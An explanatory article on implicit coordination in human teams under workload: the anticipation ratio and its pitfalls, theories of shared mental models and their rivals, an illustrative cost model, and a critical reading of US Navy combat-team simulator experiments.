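# Implicit coordination under stress: how teams that share an understanding work when there is little time to talk

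## What it means to coordinate without asking

In the psychology of teams, implicit coordination means that people fit their work together by anticipating what their teammates need, and supplying it or acting on it before anyone asks. Explicit coordination works through requests, replies, orders and stated plans. Nearly every team uses both. Researchers began studying the balance between them in the late 1980s, when early experiments suggested that good teams rely more on anticipation as their workload grows.

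Suppose a doctor in an emergency room is about to give a child a drug whose dose depends on body weight. She asks, "Weight?" and the nurse answers, "Eighteen kilos." Alternatively, the nurse sees her reach for the vial and says "Eighteen kilos" before she asks. The doctor gets the same information either way, but in the first case she pulls it by requesting it, and in the second the nurse pushes it by offering it unasked.

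Pushing halves the number of messages here, from two to one, and it also spares the doctor some effort. She does not have to notice that she lacks the figure, put a question and wait. Researchers call the time and attention that messages take from the task itself communication overhead. On a quiet shift the overhead hardly matters. It matters more as workload rises, workload being how much a team must do in the time it has. (Stress is a wider notion. It covers strain from workload, but also from ambiguity, danger or the cost of error, and studies of "teams under stress" differ in which of these they vary.)

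To make his remark at the right moment, the nurse must know that this drug is dosed by weight, that the doctor is now working out the dose, and that she does not already have the patient's weight. Psychologists call matching and compatible knowledge of the task, the situation and one another's roles a shared mental model. Rico, Sánchez-Manzanares and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination Processes in Work Teams*, separate the lasting part of that knowledge from the team's picture of what is happening at the moment, which they call a team situation model. The nurse needs both, because the rule about the drug is lasting knowledge and the hand on the vial is part of the situation model.

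He can also misjudge what the doctor needs. If she has just read the weight off the chart, his remark interrupts her and tells her nothing new. This is why Sperry (1995) insisted, in the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, that implicit communication has to fit the needs of the person who receives it, so sending more messages is not enough.

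### Volunteered information, unasked help and silent action

Much of the early research on implicit coordination rests on a 1993 definition by Daniel Serfaty, Elliot Entin and Catherine Volpe, who wrote that people who coordinate implicitly depend on "anticipation of the information and resource needs" of their teammates. The full passage, quoted in Hoeft's *Investigating the Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination in Teams* (2006), adds that people anticipate these needs through mental models of one another or a common image of the situation. Under this definition, team members pass on information or resources because they predict a need, not because someone asked, and they may send any number of messages. Hoeft reports that in the experiment Serfaty, Entin and Volpe ran, the teams that held their performance under stress significantly increased what they did unasked. Implicit coordination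 in this sense therefore involves more offers and fewer questions, while the total number of messages may fall, stay level or rise. A team that simply goes quiet when the work gets heavy does not meet the definition and may have stopped coordinating altogether.

Other researchers do use the term to mean coordinating silently, or nearly so. Butchibabu (2016) and three co-authors list several definitions in introducing an experiment on team communication. One describes implicit coordination as acting in concert with no need for overt communication, and another as interacting without consciously trying to coordinate. Rico and colleagues define it as people adjusting to each other without having to communicate directly, but they also include some communication among the four behaviours that characterise it. The first is giving teammates relevant information that they have not requested. The other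 three are proactively helping or sharing the load, monitoring the progress of the work and of teammates, and adapting one's own behaviour to what others are likely to do.

The term covers both volunteered information and unasked help. The nurse's remark is volunteered information, which an observer can count from an audio recording. If the nurse sees that the doctor's hands are full and draws up the drug himself, that is unasked help, and he may or may not speak while he does it. Hoeft distinguishes implicit coordination from ordinary backup behaviour, in which one person assists another. On her account, a teammate has to recognise the unrequested act, interpret it correctly and use it, and the team's work has to go better as a result. A syringe that the doctor never notices would therefore not count as implicit coordination.

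Team members can also coordinate through silent action. Rico and colleagues give the example of a firefighter who is laying hose up a staircase and sees that the couplings could catch on the handrail or in the corners. He estimates how much hose the colleagues nearest the fire will need and joins the lengths where the couplings cannot snag. Nobody asks him to do this or discusses it, and his colleagues may never learn that there was a problem. Researchers in this tradition identify two components of such behaviour, anticipation and dynamic adjustment. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) starts from the same pair to study coordination in space, which matters to military, police and emergency crews. Deliberately not acting can also be a form of coordination, as when someone notices that a colleague is overloaded and holds back a new job. Hoeft left such cases out of her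 own experiment because intentional inaction is so hard to observe.

*Teamwork in Acute Care Teams* (Zimmermann, 2022) describes a scheme by Michaela Kolbe and co-authors that classifies coordination by whether it concerns information or action, and whether it is explicit or implicit. Requesting a fact is explicit coordination of information. Talking to the room, as when someone reads a monitor aloud to nobody in particular, is implicit coordination of information. People coordinate action explicitly when they give instructions, and implicitly when they anticipate one another's actions.

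A researcher who counts messages will record volunteered information and some unasked help but will miss silent action entirely, so a crew that moved from telling each other things to just doing them would appear to communicate less. A training course that gets people to volunteer facts may not also get them to lay hose sensibly. Many studies do not specify which of these behaviors they mean. In Zimmermann's table of 31 original studies of implicit coordination, eight entries record no formal definition of it.

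### The anticipation ratio

Researchers usually measure a shift towards implicit coordination with the anticipation ratio. Observers count transfers of information and requests over the same period, then divide the transfers by the requests. Many studies count transfers of resources as well. Researchers commonly take a high ratio as a sign that team members are foreseeing each other's needs.

Suppose a team makes 60 transfers and 30 requests when its workload is low, a ratio of transfers to requests of 2. Under high load it makes 40 transfers and 10 requests, which doubles the ratio to 4. On the usual reading, the team has shifted strongly towards anticipation. But if every request drew exactly one reply, 30 of the 60 transfers under low load were replies, as were 10 of the 40 under high load, so the team made 30 unrequested transfers in both cases.

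| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Transfers | 60 | 40 |
| Requests | 30 | 10 |
| Anticipation ratio | 2 | 4 |
| Transfers in reply to a request | 30 | 10 |
| Unprompted transfers | 30 | 30 |

The team volunteered 30 items both times. It did no more anticipating under pressure than before; it only asked less.

Write T for transfers, R for requests and U for unprompted transfers. If each request gets one reply, then T = R + U, and the ratio T/R equals 1 + U/R. This ratio can rise because U has risen, as the theory predicts, or because R has fallen. People may have asked less because the same 30 offers were better aimed and met needs that would otherwise have led to questions, which would be implicit coordination in the full sense. They may also have asked less because they needed to know less, or because they were too busy to ask and went without. The ratio is 4 in all of these cases.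 Unprompted transfers have also gone from half of all transfers to three-quarters, but a team can produce that change merely by asking fewer questions.

If each request gets one reply, a ratio above one shows only that team members pushed some information. With 60 transfers and 40 requests, the ratio is 1.5, but 40 of the transfers were pulled and only 20 pushed. Team members push more than they pull only when the ratio is above two, although Butchibabu and co-authors give the common reading that this happens above one. Their definition, as worded, also divides total communications, rather than transfers, by requests. Because requests are themselves communications, that version can never fall below one, and the invented team would score at least 3 and 5 instead of 2 and 4. Anyone who compares ratios across studies needs to check how each was calculated.

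Unanswered requests make the ratio an even less reliable guide to how much information the team offered unprompted. If the team had replied to only half of its ten questions under high load, 35 of its 40 transfers would have been unprompted and the ratio would still be 4. Hoeft warned in 2006 against relying on this index alone. She pointed out that asking less and offering more may occur in different people, at different times and for different purposes, and that a study should report each separately. Other measures also have faults, but much of the argument about how pressure affects teams has relied on this one.

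### Where the idea came from

David Kleinman and Daniel Serfaty reported the founding experiment in 1989. As Hoeft describes it, teams of two had to allocate resources to tasks, and the experimenters varied the workload by changing the tempo at which tasks arrived. At low and moderate tempo, the partners coordinated mostly by explicit messages. At high tempo, they communicated less and performed just as well. They made fewer requests for resources and more unsolicited transfers, and in the better teams nearly every transfer under high workload was unsolicited. Kleinman and Serfaty called this implicit coordination and attributed it to "mutual mental models" that let each partner anticipate the other.

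The hypothesis of that period was more elaborate than the one later authors tend to cite. The National Science Foundation (1989) funded a University of Connecticut project with the working hypothesis that teams prefer to coordinate explicitly when they have little to do, rely on internal models of each other under moderate workload, and replace on-the-spot coordination with advance planning under high workload. Serfaty and Kleinman (1990), in *Adaption processes in team decisionmaking and coordination*, proposed much the same sequence after six years of experiments, and added that teams with a hierarchy also fall back on direction by the leader once the workload is heavy enough.

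Later summaries mostly omit the last stage, but it affects what counts as a test of the hypothesis. Studies have no common scale for "moderate" and "high" load. Kleinman and Serfaty's pairs were still coordinating explicitly at what the experimenters called moderate tempo, where the Connecticut hypothesis predicts they would rely on internal models. If an experiment compares two levels of load and finds no shift, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the higher level may have exceeded the range in which anticipation works. Only studies with several levels of load, or with an independent measure of how hard the team was pressed, can distinguish between these explanations.

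The best-known setting for the idea is the US Navy. After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, the Navy funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. According to Sperry, the programme sought ways to train and support commanders that would nearly eliminate catastrophic errors, especially in telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones. Alphatech, where Serfaty worked, studied how teams in a ship's combat information centre adapt when the tactical situation changes, then tested with serving officers whether training could help teams adapt better. The idea has since spread to medicine, aviation and industry. David and co-authors (2026) still give shifting between explicit and implicit communication as an example of how teams keep working when demands fluctuate.

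### Three claims inside the popular finding

The popular version of the finding is roughly that good teams stop asking for information and start offering it when pressure rises, that they do this because they share an understanding, and that this keeps their performance up. Butchibabu and co-authors present a version of it as established background, writing that teammates who shift to implicit coordination under time pressure finish faster than those who stay explicit. The popular version combines three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

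One claim is that a higher workload causes teams to shift to implicit coordination. To test this, a researcher has to observe the same teams at different workloads and see whether their messages change. Comparing good teams with poor ones is not enough, since good teams may volunteer more information at any workload. Hoeft's review of the early literature identifies this problem in a 1996 experiment by Volpe and co-authors, where better teams volunteered significantly more information but the result was not specific to high workload.

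Another claim is that shared understanding makes the shift to implicit coordination possible, but early arguments for it were circular. Sperry thought the beauty of implicit communication was that it reveals shared mental models. Several early researchers reasoned the same way, inferring a common model from the fact that teams volunteered information and then using that model to explain why they volunteered it. A test needs a measure of what people know that does not come from counting their messages. Hoeft found two earlier studies that had such a measure, and neither detected a significant relationship between shared models and the messages in question. People may also volunteer a fact because an instructor told them to, or because the next line of a checklist calls for it, and Hoeft excluded highly proceduralised tasks for that reason.

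The last claim, and the one that matters in practice, is that the shift protects performance. A correlation between volunteering information and success is weak evidence for this, because people who know their jobs well tend to perform better and also have less to ask. The stronger test is to get teams to volunteer more information, through training or planning, and see whether they hold up better under a heavy workload than teams without that training or planning.

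Volunteering information saves overhead but has drawbacks. Butchibabu and co-authors note that additional communication can overload the people who receive it. Gwen Wittenbaum and co-authors, whose work Zimmermann summarises, warned that coordination can fail when team members rely too heavily on assumptions about how the others will approach the task. Asking a question takes time, but it also reveals that somebody lacks something or sees the situation differently. If the doctor and the nurse have both read eighteen kilos off another child's chart, neither has a reason to ask about the weight or check it.

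## Theories of how shared understanding replaces requests

A nurse who volunteers a child's weight has to work out for himself what a request would have told him. Theories of implicit coordination are attempts to explain how people do this, and they differ on whether it requires a shared model.

### From noticing a change to acting on it

Suppose the child's blood pressure starts to fall while the doctor is facing away from the monitor, preparing a sedative that could lower it further. The nurse has to notice the fall, work out who needs to know, judge whether that person already knows, and then speak, act or stay silent.

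He can notice the fall soon enough only if he knows what pressure is normal for a child of this age and which changes come before trouble. Zimmermann draws here on action regulation theory, the psychologist Winfried Hacker's account of how people pursue goals. In that theory, signals that something needs doing link a person's knowledge to their behaviour. Experts know more of these signals, so they often see the need to act sooner than novices do.

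To infer who needs the information, a team member must know the others' roles and the order of the work. The falling pressure matters to the doctor because the sedative comes next, but it doesn't matter to the porter. *Teamwork in multi-person systems* lists both kinds of knowledge among the things team members must know, as the characteristics of particular teammates and the sequence of tasks. It also lists associations between cues and strategies.

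The nurse must then judge whether the doctor has already seen the monitor. The psychologist Herbert Clark, whom Zimmermann cites, used the term "common ground" for the knowledge and assumptions that two people share and know they share. The two people have to keep updating their common ground as they work. The nurse can do this easily because he sees which way the doctor is facing. People who work apart have fewer cues. Cramton (2001) identified five ways in which mutual knowledge fails in dispersed teams. Partners fail to explain their own circumstances or remember each other's, hold different information, misjudge which information matters to the other side, receive news at different speeds, and cannot tell what a silence means.

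Finally, he chooses whether to say "Pressure's falling", fetch fluids, or keep quiet because she has just turned to look. He needs to know what he has authority to do, how badly an interruption would disturb her, and how she will interpret what he does. If he keeps quiet because he thinks she has seen the monitor, she may take his silence to mean that the pressure is fine.

People do not have to reason through these steps consciously. Action regulation theory allows for several levels of control, from deliberate thought to automatic movement, and a practised nurse may speak before he has formed any opinion about what the doctor knows. This makes the steps hard to study. If the nurse says nothing, he may have missed the fall, wrongly assumed that the doctor had seen it, or rightly judged that she had, and researchers cannot tell which from an audio recording.

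### Shared mental models and the cost of talking

*Shared mental models in expert team decision making* (Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse, 1993) gave the explanation that most later work builds on. In this account, people can anticipate one another because they bring compatible knowledge to the task. This knowledge lets them explain events in the same way and form matching expectations of what will happen next, so each can adjust to the task and to the others. Zimmermann lists what these shared mental models contain: procedures and strategies, the available technology, conditions in the environment, roles, teammates' strengths and weaknesses, and the group's rules for coordinating.

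Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the teammate serve different steps. A nurse and a doctor who trained on the same protocol but have never met share a model of the task, so the nurse can tell that the pressure matters to the doctor's next move. He does not know whether she tends to watch the monitor herself. *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000) distinguished task-based from team-based models and measured how closely teammates' models matched by having each person independently rate pairs of concepts. This measure does not depend on counting messages, so it avoids the circular reasoning of the early studies.

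People whose mental models match closely can still coordinate badly, because they can share a mistake. Rico and colleagues therefore want researchers to assess how accurate a team's knowledge is as well as how far its members agree. They also discuss George Huber and Kyle Lewis's idea of cross-understanding, which is how well each person understands what the others know, believe or prefer. To judge what the doctor has missed, the nurse needs to be right about what she thinks but doesn't need to think like her, so cross-understanding seems more relevant here than similarity.

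The theory was also meant for a particular kind of team. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) put medical and military teams at one end of a spectrum, because their members do highly interdependent work under time pressure and need similar enough knowledge to anticipate one another and synchronise their actions. At the other end are teams that mainly make decisions, such as groups of software designers or management consultants.

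In a 2004 chapter, Jean MacMillan, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty explained that anticipation should help teams because it reduces communication overhead, which their subtitle calls "the hidden cost of team cognition". Rico and colleagues also credit them with distinguishing the team situation model from lasting knowledge. Lasting knowledge of roles and procedures stays useful for months, and a team can build it up when it has time to talk. A situation model goes out of date whenever the situation changes, and unless everyone can see the change, someone has to send a message to update it. Shared understanding can therefore reduce the number of messages a team needs under pressure, but it can rarely eliminate them.

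### When the team should go back to talking

Ramón Rico and three co-authors developed these ideas into a fuller theory in *Team Implicit Coordination Processes* (2008). They modelled how situation models and implicit coordination develop together, and which features of a team and its setting help or hinder this. Team members use lasting knowledge to build the situation model, which lets them anticipate needs and then adjust to one another as events unfold. Rico and colleagues later illustrated the sequence with a soccer team. The players use their knowledge of the game to recognise an attack by their opponents and settle on a counterattack. They can then predict the passes the forwards will need.

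Implicit coordination requires both anticipation and dynamic adjustment. A nurse who correctly foresees that the doctor will want a drug, but keeps preparing it after the doctor changes her mind, has anticipated without adjusting.

In this theory, implicit coordination helps most where stopping to plan would slow the team down, such as under time pressure, in highly interdependent work, or when people work at a distance. Distance fits this list less well because, although communicating may be harder for distant partners, Cramton's dispersed teams had trouble with the shared knowledge they would need to coordinate without messages.

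Rico and different co-authors then divided a team's work into phases. They expected members to talk and plan beforehand, coordinate more implicitly during the action as long as the plan still works, and talk again when they review the result. They expected long-standing teams to need less explicit coordination in every phase, but also to skimp on the review because of complacency or fixed views of what each member contributes.

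*Building team effectiveness through adaptation* (2019) extends the theory to changes in the task. A change matters only when the team's mental model no longer fits the situation, and whether that happens depends on the team's members, structure and state. The team then has to change its mix of implicit and explicit coordination. Rico and colleagues had already proposed in their 2011 review that explicit coordination should increase when people's picture of what is happening differs from what they expected. For example, if the child's pressure falls for no reason that the protocol covers, the doctor and nurse should start asking each other questions.

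On this theory, a team under heavy pressure should make fewer requests when it has more work of a familiar kind, and more requests when something surprises it. Emergencies often bring both at once, so an experimenter who speeds up the task and also introduces something new cannot separate the two effects. Researchers also need to establish, beforehand or by a separate measure, that the team's shared model no longer fits the situation. If they infer this from the fact that the team began to ask questions, no result could count against the theory.

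In *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training*, David, Hoogeboom and colleagues (2026) distinguish periods of orderly, recurring coordination, which they call equilibrium, from periods of "ataxia", in which people try out new and less predictable behaviour. A team that never leaves its orderly pattern becomes brittle, and one that never finds a new pattern may fall apart. So a burst of questions after a surprise could be a healthy sign, provided the team settles down again.

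### A small cost model

The arithmetic model below shows what follows from the idea that talking takes time. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let a request take r seconds, a message s seconds and the wait for an answer w seconds. The nurse has a piece of information that the doctor will need with probability p. If he pushes it, the team spends s seconds whether or not she needs it. If he waits to be asked, the team spends r + s + w seconds, but only if the need arises, so the average cost is p(r + s + w). Pushing is cheaper when

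p > s / (r + s + w).

With r = 5, s = 5 and w = 10, the threshold is 5/20, or 0.25. The nurse should offer anything the doctor has more than a one-in-four chance of needing. If a heavier load makes her wait 40 seconds for an answer, the threshold falls to 5/50, or 0.10.

The model predicts more pushing under load, as the founding experimenters did, but it does so without assuming any shared understanding, because only the wait for answers changes. Two strangers who noticed the delay would have the same reason to volunteer more information. A shift towards pushing is therefore weak evidence that a team shares a mental model.

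The model also implies that most of the extra messages will be useless, because they concern items with a 10 to 25 percent chance of being needed. If volunteered information stayed as useful under load as it was before, that would suggest that people were judging needs better and not merely lowering their standards for what to send.

Shared understanding enters the model through p. Suppose the nurse has ten items and the doctor needs three of them. If he cannot tell which three, each has a 0.3 chance of being needed, which is above either threshold, so he should push all ten. That takes 50 seconds. If he knows which three she needs, he can push only those in 15 seconds.

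The model's main omission is the receiver's attention. An unrequested message interrupts the doctor, whereas a reply reaches her when she is waiting for it. If a is the number of seconds she loses to each interruption, the threshold becomes (s + a)/(r + s + w). When the load is light and a is 5, the threshold is 10/20, or 0.50. If a heavier load lengthens the wait to 40 seconds and raises a to 20, because she has more to lose track of, the threshold is 25/50, still 0.50, and the load gives the nurse no reason to push more. If she lost 30 seconds to each interruption, he should push less than before.

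| Total cost in seconds, ten items of which three are needed | Light load, no interruption cost | Heavy load, no interruption cost | Light load, a = 5 | Heavy load, a = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait to be asked | 60 | 150 | 60 | 150 |
| Push all ten | 50 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Push only the three | 15 | 15 | 30 | 75 |

Once interruptions are counted as harmful, pushing everything becomes the worst policy at both levels of load, and pushing the right three items remains the best. Knowing what a teammate needs helps much more in the last column than in the first. How much receivers actually suffer has to be measured. *Coordination, Overload and Team Performance* (Lerch, Cadiz and colleagues, 1998) found that the amount of communication in management teams helped predict both how well they coordinated and how overloaded they were, but only coordination predicted success. Managers can perhaps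 cope with an overload that would hurt a crew with seconds to act.

Acting silently loses time when someone guesses wrong. If they guess right with probability q and a wrong guess takes L seconds to fix, the average loss is (1 − q)L seconds. With q = 0.95, the average loss is 3 seconds when a mistake takes one minute to fix and 30 seconds when it takes ten minutes. Saying the intended action aloud first takes 5 seconds. Assuming that a teammate who hears the announcement would catch the error, speaking is faster on average than silence for the ten-minute mistake but slower for the one-minute mistake.

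The comparison with asking first is more worrying. Under the light load, a question and its answer take 20 seconds, so asking is better than risking a ten-minute mistake. Under the heavy load they take 50 seconds, while a silent guess loses an average of 30, so guessing looks better. But load may also make people guess worse. If q drops to 0.90, guessing loses an average of 60 seconds and asking is faster again, although people who haven't noticed that their judgement has worsened will still guess. Seconds are also a poor measure of the harm a wrong dose can do.

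The model also understates the case for pushing information, because it assumes that the doctor will ask whenever she needs something. She cannot ask about a fall in blood pressure that she does not suspect. If the team waits for her to ask, she never finds out, and the patient may come to harm.

### Accounts that do without a shared model

The theories described so far place the important knowledge in the heads of individual team members. *Cognition in crisis management teams* (2020) contrasts these knowledge-based theories with interaction-based ones. The main interaction-based theory is interactive team cognition, developed by the psychologist Nancy Cooke with Gorman and other colleagues. In *Interactive team cognition*, they claim that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or product of the team, that researchers should measure it at the level of the team, and that it cannot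 be separated from its context.

On this view, the doctor and nurse's joint thinking consists in the doctor making his remark after the nurse reaches for the vial and before she draws up the dose. A questionnaire can show how similarly they understand the drug protocol, but it doesn't capture this interaction. To study it, a researcher would record who speaks or acts after whom, how quickly, and how the pattern changes when something goes wrong.

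Gorman and Wiltshire (2022), in *A Typology for the Application of Team Coordination Dynamics*, use the mathematics of dynamical systems to describe converging knowledge as a fixed point, a state that the team approaches and returns to after a disturbance. They argue that teams in real settings mostly do not settle in this way and keep changing how they coordinate to stay effective. One or a few questionnaires cannot capture these changes because they give only snapshots of the team.

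The two camps disagree less than this suggests. In a conversation with Serfaty on the podcast MindWorks, Cooke herself linked knowing what everyone else on the team is doing to a reduced need to talk. The dispute is largely over where team cognition resides and how to measure it. The interactive theory explains well why people who know the same things can still coordinate badly, but it explains less well why the nurse spoke up on this occasion. A record of the interaction shows that his remark came at the right moment, but not how he could tell that it was the right moment.

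Sport researchers Silva, Garganta and colleagues (2013) propose a more radical alternative in *Shared Knowledge or Shared Affordances?*. They deny that players need a shared internal representation while they are playing. They start from James Gibson's idea of affordances, the opportunities for action that people perceive directly in their surroundings. A player who runs into open space creates an opportunity for a pass, and the teammate with the ball sees it. Through practice, players learn to perceive what others can do and what others make possible for them. They then form "synergies", groups in which each player's movements constrain the others', so nobody has to work out every move separately.

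Silva and colleagues do leave a role for shared knowledge before the match. They use Gibson's distinction between "knowledge about" the environment, which comes through words, pictures and video, and "knowledge of" it, which means perceiving what one can do and doing it. A coach's talk can influence what players intend, but in this account players rely on perception once play begins. For example, during the run-up to a rehearsed free kick, the kicker sees that opponents have blocked his teammates' planned runs, so he shoots at goal instead of crossing. Silva and colleagues object that no theory of shared knowledge has shown how a group of players could revise their mental models together within seconds. They also cite interviews with a basketball team whose players could describe all their teammates' behaviour after the match but had attended to only one or two teammates during it.

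The objection about speed counts against any theory in which players must update a full picture of the game together. It counts less against the theory of Rico and colleagues, who expect fast adjustment to rest partly on knowledge that people already have. Silva and colleagues also object that a representation cannot exist outside an individual organism, but theories of shared mental models mostly require only that each person have knowledge compatible with the others'. Years of attunement to a teammate's movements may also be a kind of knowledge.

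The ecological account explains implicit coordination well when people can see what is needed, as when a firefighter sees where a hose will snag or someone moves out of a colleague's way. It works much less well for information that isn't visible, such as the child's weight. The doctor cannot tell that the child weighs eighteen kilos by watching the nurse, and there may be no visible sign of whether somebody has already told her. Much of what naval officers, pilots and nurses volunteer is information of this kind.

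### Observations that would separate the theories

An experiment could test whether people keep track of what their teammates know. A nurse would learn either that the laboratory had phoned the doctor ten minutes earlier with a blood result or that it had failed to reach her, and everything in the room would look the same in both cases. If the nurse offers the result only when the doctor has not heard it, he is relying on a memory of what she knows, as the knowledge-based theories require. If he offers it equally often in both cases, he is probably following a habit or a rule about blood results.

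Blocking teammates' view of one another would test the ecological account. If they coordinate by watching one another, they should do much worse immediately, but if they rely on common knowledge, they should manage for a while, until their understandings of the situation diverge. A mixed result is quite likely, with silent physical help declining at once and the volunteering of facts declining later.

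Experimenters can test whether teams make fewer requests because waiting for answers takes too long by adding a delay to the voice link without changing the workload. If newly formed teams then volunteer more information, the delay alone can produce the shift from requesting information to volunteering it. In that case, the same shift under a heavy workload may not be due to shared understanding.

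A researcher could test the predicted return to explicit coordination by varying tempo and novelty separately. Rico and co-authors should expect teams to make fewer requests when familiar work speeds up, and more when the rules change without warning, even at a slow tempo. If requests fell in both cases, and the teams that asked least after the rule change did best, the results would seriously weaken their theory.

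If familiarity with particular teammates matters most, a team should do worse when equally trained strangers replace some of its members. Gorman and Wiltshire describe an experiment with crews operating a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Mixing the crews after a break led to more stable patterns of communication than keeping them intact, and greater stability predicted how well crews coped with novel disruptions. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that long acquaintance is always an advantage. It does not refute Cannon-Bowers and colleagues, since members of the mixed crews had all learned the same task and may have shared all the knowledge of it they needed.

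## Simulator experiments with naval officers

In the early 1990s the US Navy paid for a series of experiments in which officers worked as a warship's combat team under lighter and heavier workloads. The teams were larger than the pairs in Kleinman and Serfaty's founding experiment, and most members already knew the job. In the biggest experiment, researchers also trained members of some teams to anticipate one another, which let them test whether people can learn implicit coordination and whether learning it helps them.

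In Serfaty, Entin and Volpe's 1993 experiment, the teams that held up under stress did more without being asked. The experiment had only 20 officers in five teams, so a single unusual team could create or hide such a pattern.

The later training experiment had 12 teams. Green, who took part as a student at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, compared the teams' scores before and after training in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (1994). Sperry, at the same school, compared the best teams with the weakest. *Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) summarises the experiment for Alphatech, which designed it. Serfaty, Entin and Johnston published another account in 1998, and Entin and Serfaty another in 1999. All five works draw on the same 60 people, so they are not independent confirmations.

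### The job and the people who did it

Each team ran the air defence of a simulated warship in the Arabian Gulf. Ships and aircraft appeared on the screens as contacts, and the team had to work out which were friendly, neutral or hostile, warn off any that came too close, and decide what to do about those that kept coming. A tactical action officer made the decisions and led four subordinates. The identification supervisor usually tracked ships, and the tactical information coordinator helped track aircraft. The anti-air warfare coordinator dealt with aircraft that might attack, and the electronic warfare supervisor identified radars and other emitters and matched them to the contacts the others were tracking. Leaders could divide the work differently, and some gave two subordinates half the compass each.

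Everyone wore a headset with the team's own talk in one ear and outside radio traffic in the other. Role players voiced the battle group's commander, a friendly helicopter and passing airliners. A scenario lasted 25 to 30 minutes, and the designers often left a contact's intentions unresolved. According to Green, this kept the outcome of one scenario from influencing decisions in the next. It also meant that nobody could score a team simply by whether it had fired at the right aircraft.

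The high-stress scenarios had more contacts, and more ambiguous contacts, than the low-stress ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of workload and uncertainty. In the seven teams that Sperry analysed, average ratings on a standard workload questionnaire rose from 8.3 in the low-stress scenarios to 10.9 in the high-stress ones, and the leaders' ratings rose from 9.4 to 13.6.

The participants were 59 military officers and one civilian. Half came from Monterey and half from the Surface Warfare Officers School in Newport, Rhode Island. Forty-four were from the Navy. Seventeen of the 60 had never served at sea, although every team leader had worked as a tactical action officer. Most participants were experienced, and they shared a profession and a set of procedures. But the organisers had formed the teams for the experiment, so members had had little time to learn one another's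 habits.

### What the training consisted of

Every team learned the simulator, did some practice runs, and then went through one low-stress and one high-stress scenario. The researchers then gave each team one of three treatments and had it complete another scenario of each kind. They varied the order of the scenarios. Each treatment went to four teams, two from each site.

Four teams received adaptation training. They learned to recognise signs of stress in themselves and their colleagues, and then several ways to adapt to it as a team, mainly by changing how they coordinated. They watched scripted videos of crews using these methods well and badly, practised them in two scenarios, and finished with a video in which a retired rear admiral explained the importance of teamwork.

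Another four teams took the same course, but the leader was also prompted every three minutes to give the whole team a short report of how he saw the situation, and his subordinates learned how to interpret and use it. The idea was that people who knew the leader's view would need to speak up only about things that did not fit it. The remaining four teams were a control group and had no training in coordination.

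Such a short course had plenty of room to make a difference. Sperry, a serving lieutenant, wrote that naval combat teams learned little about communicating beyond one instruction, "Do not clutter the communication network with unnecessary chatter." People can follow that rule by saying less, but it doesn't help them decide what a colleague needs to hear.

### Scores before and after training

Two naval officers at each site, some of them retired, listened to the teams and scored them from 1 to 7 on 12 items of performance and 15 of teamwork. Green reports these averages:

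| | Control | Adaptation training | Adaptation training plus leader's updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance before | 3.56 | 3.56 | 4.69 |
| Performance after | 3.58 | 4.28 | 5.52 |
| Gain in performance | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Teamwork before | 3.40 | 3.54 | 4.56 |
| Teamwork after | 3.53 | 4.26 | 5.42 |
| Gain in teamwork | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The control teams hardly improved, so familiarity with the simulator does not explain the gains in the other two groups. If training had no effect, Green's tests would give differences this large only about one time in a hundred, both for performance and for teamwork.

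Those odds overstate the evidence. Green's analysis treated each team's low-stress and high-stress scores as separate cases, as if 24 teams had taken part, although a team that does well in one scenario tends to do well in the other. The gains were also uneven. Green noted dramatic improvement in two of the eight runs by teams that had adaptation training without updates. With four teams in a group, two such runs can account for much of the average gain.

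The effect of the leader's updates is even harder to judge. The teams with updates finished 1.24 points ahead of the other trained teams, but they had started more than a point ahead and gained only 0.12 more in performance. Comparing gains may understate the updates' effect, because teams that start high have less room to improve. In Green's analysis, each extra point before training was associated with an extra 0.54 points afterwards. At that rate, the head start accounts for about 0.61 points of the final gap, leaving 0.63. Green thought the updates looked beneficial, but he did not test whether the difference could have arisen by chance.

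The raters may also have influenced the results. Those in Monterey scored more generously than those in Newport, but this difference should roughly cancel out because each group had two teams from each site. A more serious worry is that the raters listened to the voice network, so they could presumably hear which leaders gave regular reports and guess which teams had received the fullest training.

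Green's performance scores do not support Serfaty's claim that the training improved performance "especially in conditions of high stress". The teams with adaptation training alone gained more in the low-stress scenarios, and the teams with updates gained about equally in both. The teamwork scores support the claim better, since after training the control teams scored lower under high stress while the trained teams held steady. But Green's analysis did not test whether the benefit of training depended on the level of stress.

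Green also found no significant effect of stress on performance. This makes it harder to use the experiment as evidence that implicit coordination protects teams under pressure. If teams do not clearly perform worse in heavy scenarios, an improvement after training may be just as useful on a quiet watch. Green doubted that a laboratory could reproduce the stress of command at sea, where a single unknown aircraft on a threatening course might worry a crew as much as a screen full of contacts.

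### What happened to the messages

People who cite the experiment usually leave out two results from the 1998 and 1999 papers. Teams communicated less after training, but only in the low-stress scenarios, and the 1998 study found no difference in anticipation between low and high stress.

Neither result fits the theory of communication overhead. The trained teams cut their talk when they had time to spare, but if teams stop asking in order to save time, they should cut most when they are busiest. Anticipation did not differ between the two loads, which suggests that the course gave people a habit of volunteering information however busy they were. That habit may be worth having, but it is not the shift under pressure that the training was meant to produce.

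Sperry's counts are further evidence against a shift. Two psychologists sat in on the scenarios, one recording the leader's messages and the other the subordinates', and marked each message as a request, a transfer or an acknowledgement. They had practised on recordings of helicopter pilots until they agreed 85 per cent of the time. Sperry used only the scenarios that followed training, from the four teams with the highest performance ratings and the three with the lowest. The table shows these teams' messages per minute, with the last row calculated from the two above it.

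| | Low stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 6.08 | 8.04 |
| Requests | 1.55 | 2.29 |
| Transfers | 2.95 | 3.83 |
| Transfers per request | 1.90 | 1.67 |

Under high stress, people sent more messages of every kind, but requests rose by 48 per cent and transfers by only 30 per cent. Leaders' requests rose most, by 72 per cent. The anticipation ratio therefore fell, although the theory predicts a rise.

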